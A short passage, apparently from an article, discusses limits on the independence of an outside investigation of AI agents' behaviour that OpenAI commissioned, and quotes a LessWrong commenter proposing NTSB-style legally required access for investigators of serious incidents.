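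Independence is harder to secure. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues' investigation, agreed its seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but also that they considered how their wording might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The commenter suggests that the law should require this access for incidents above a set severity if companies won't grant it voluntarily.
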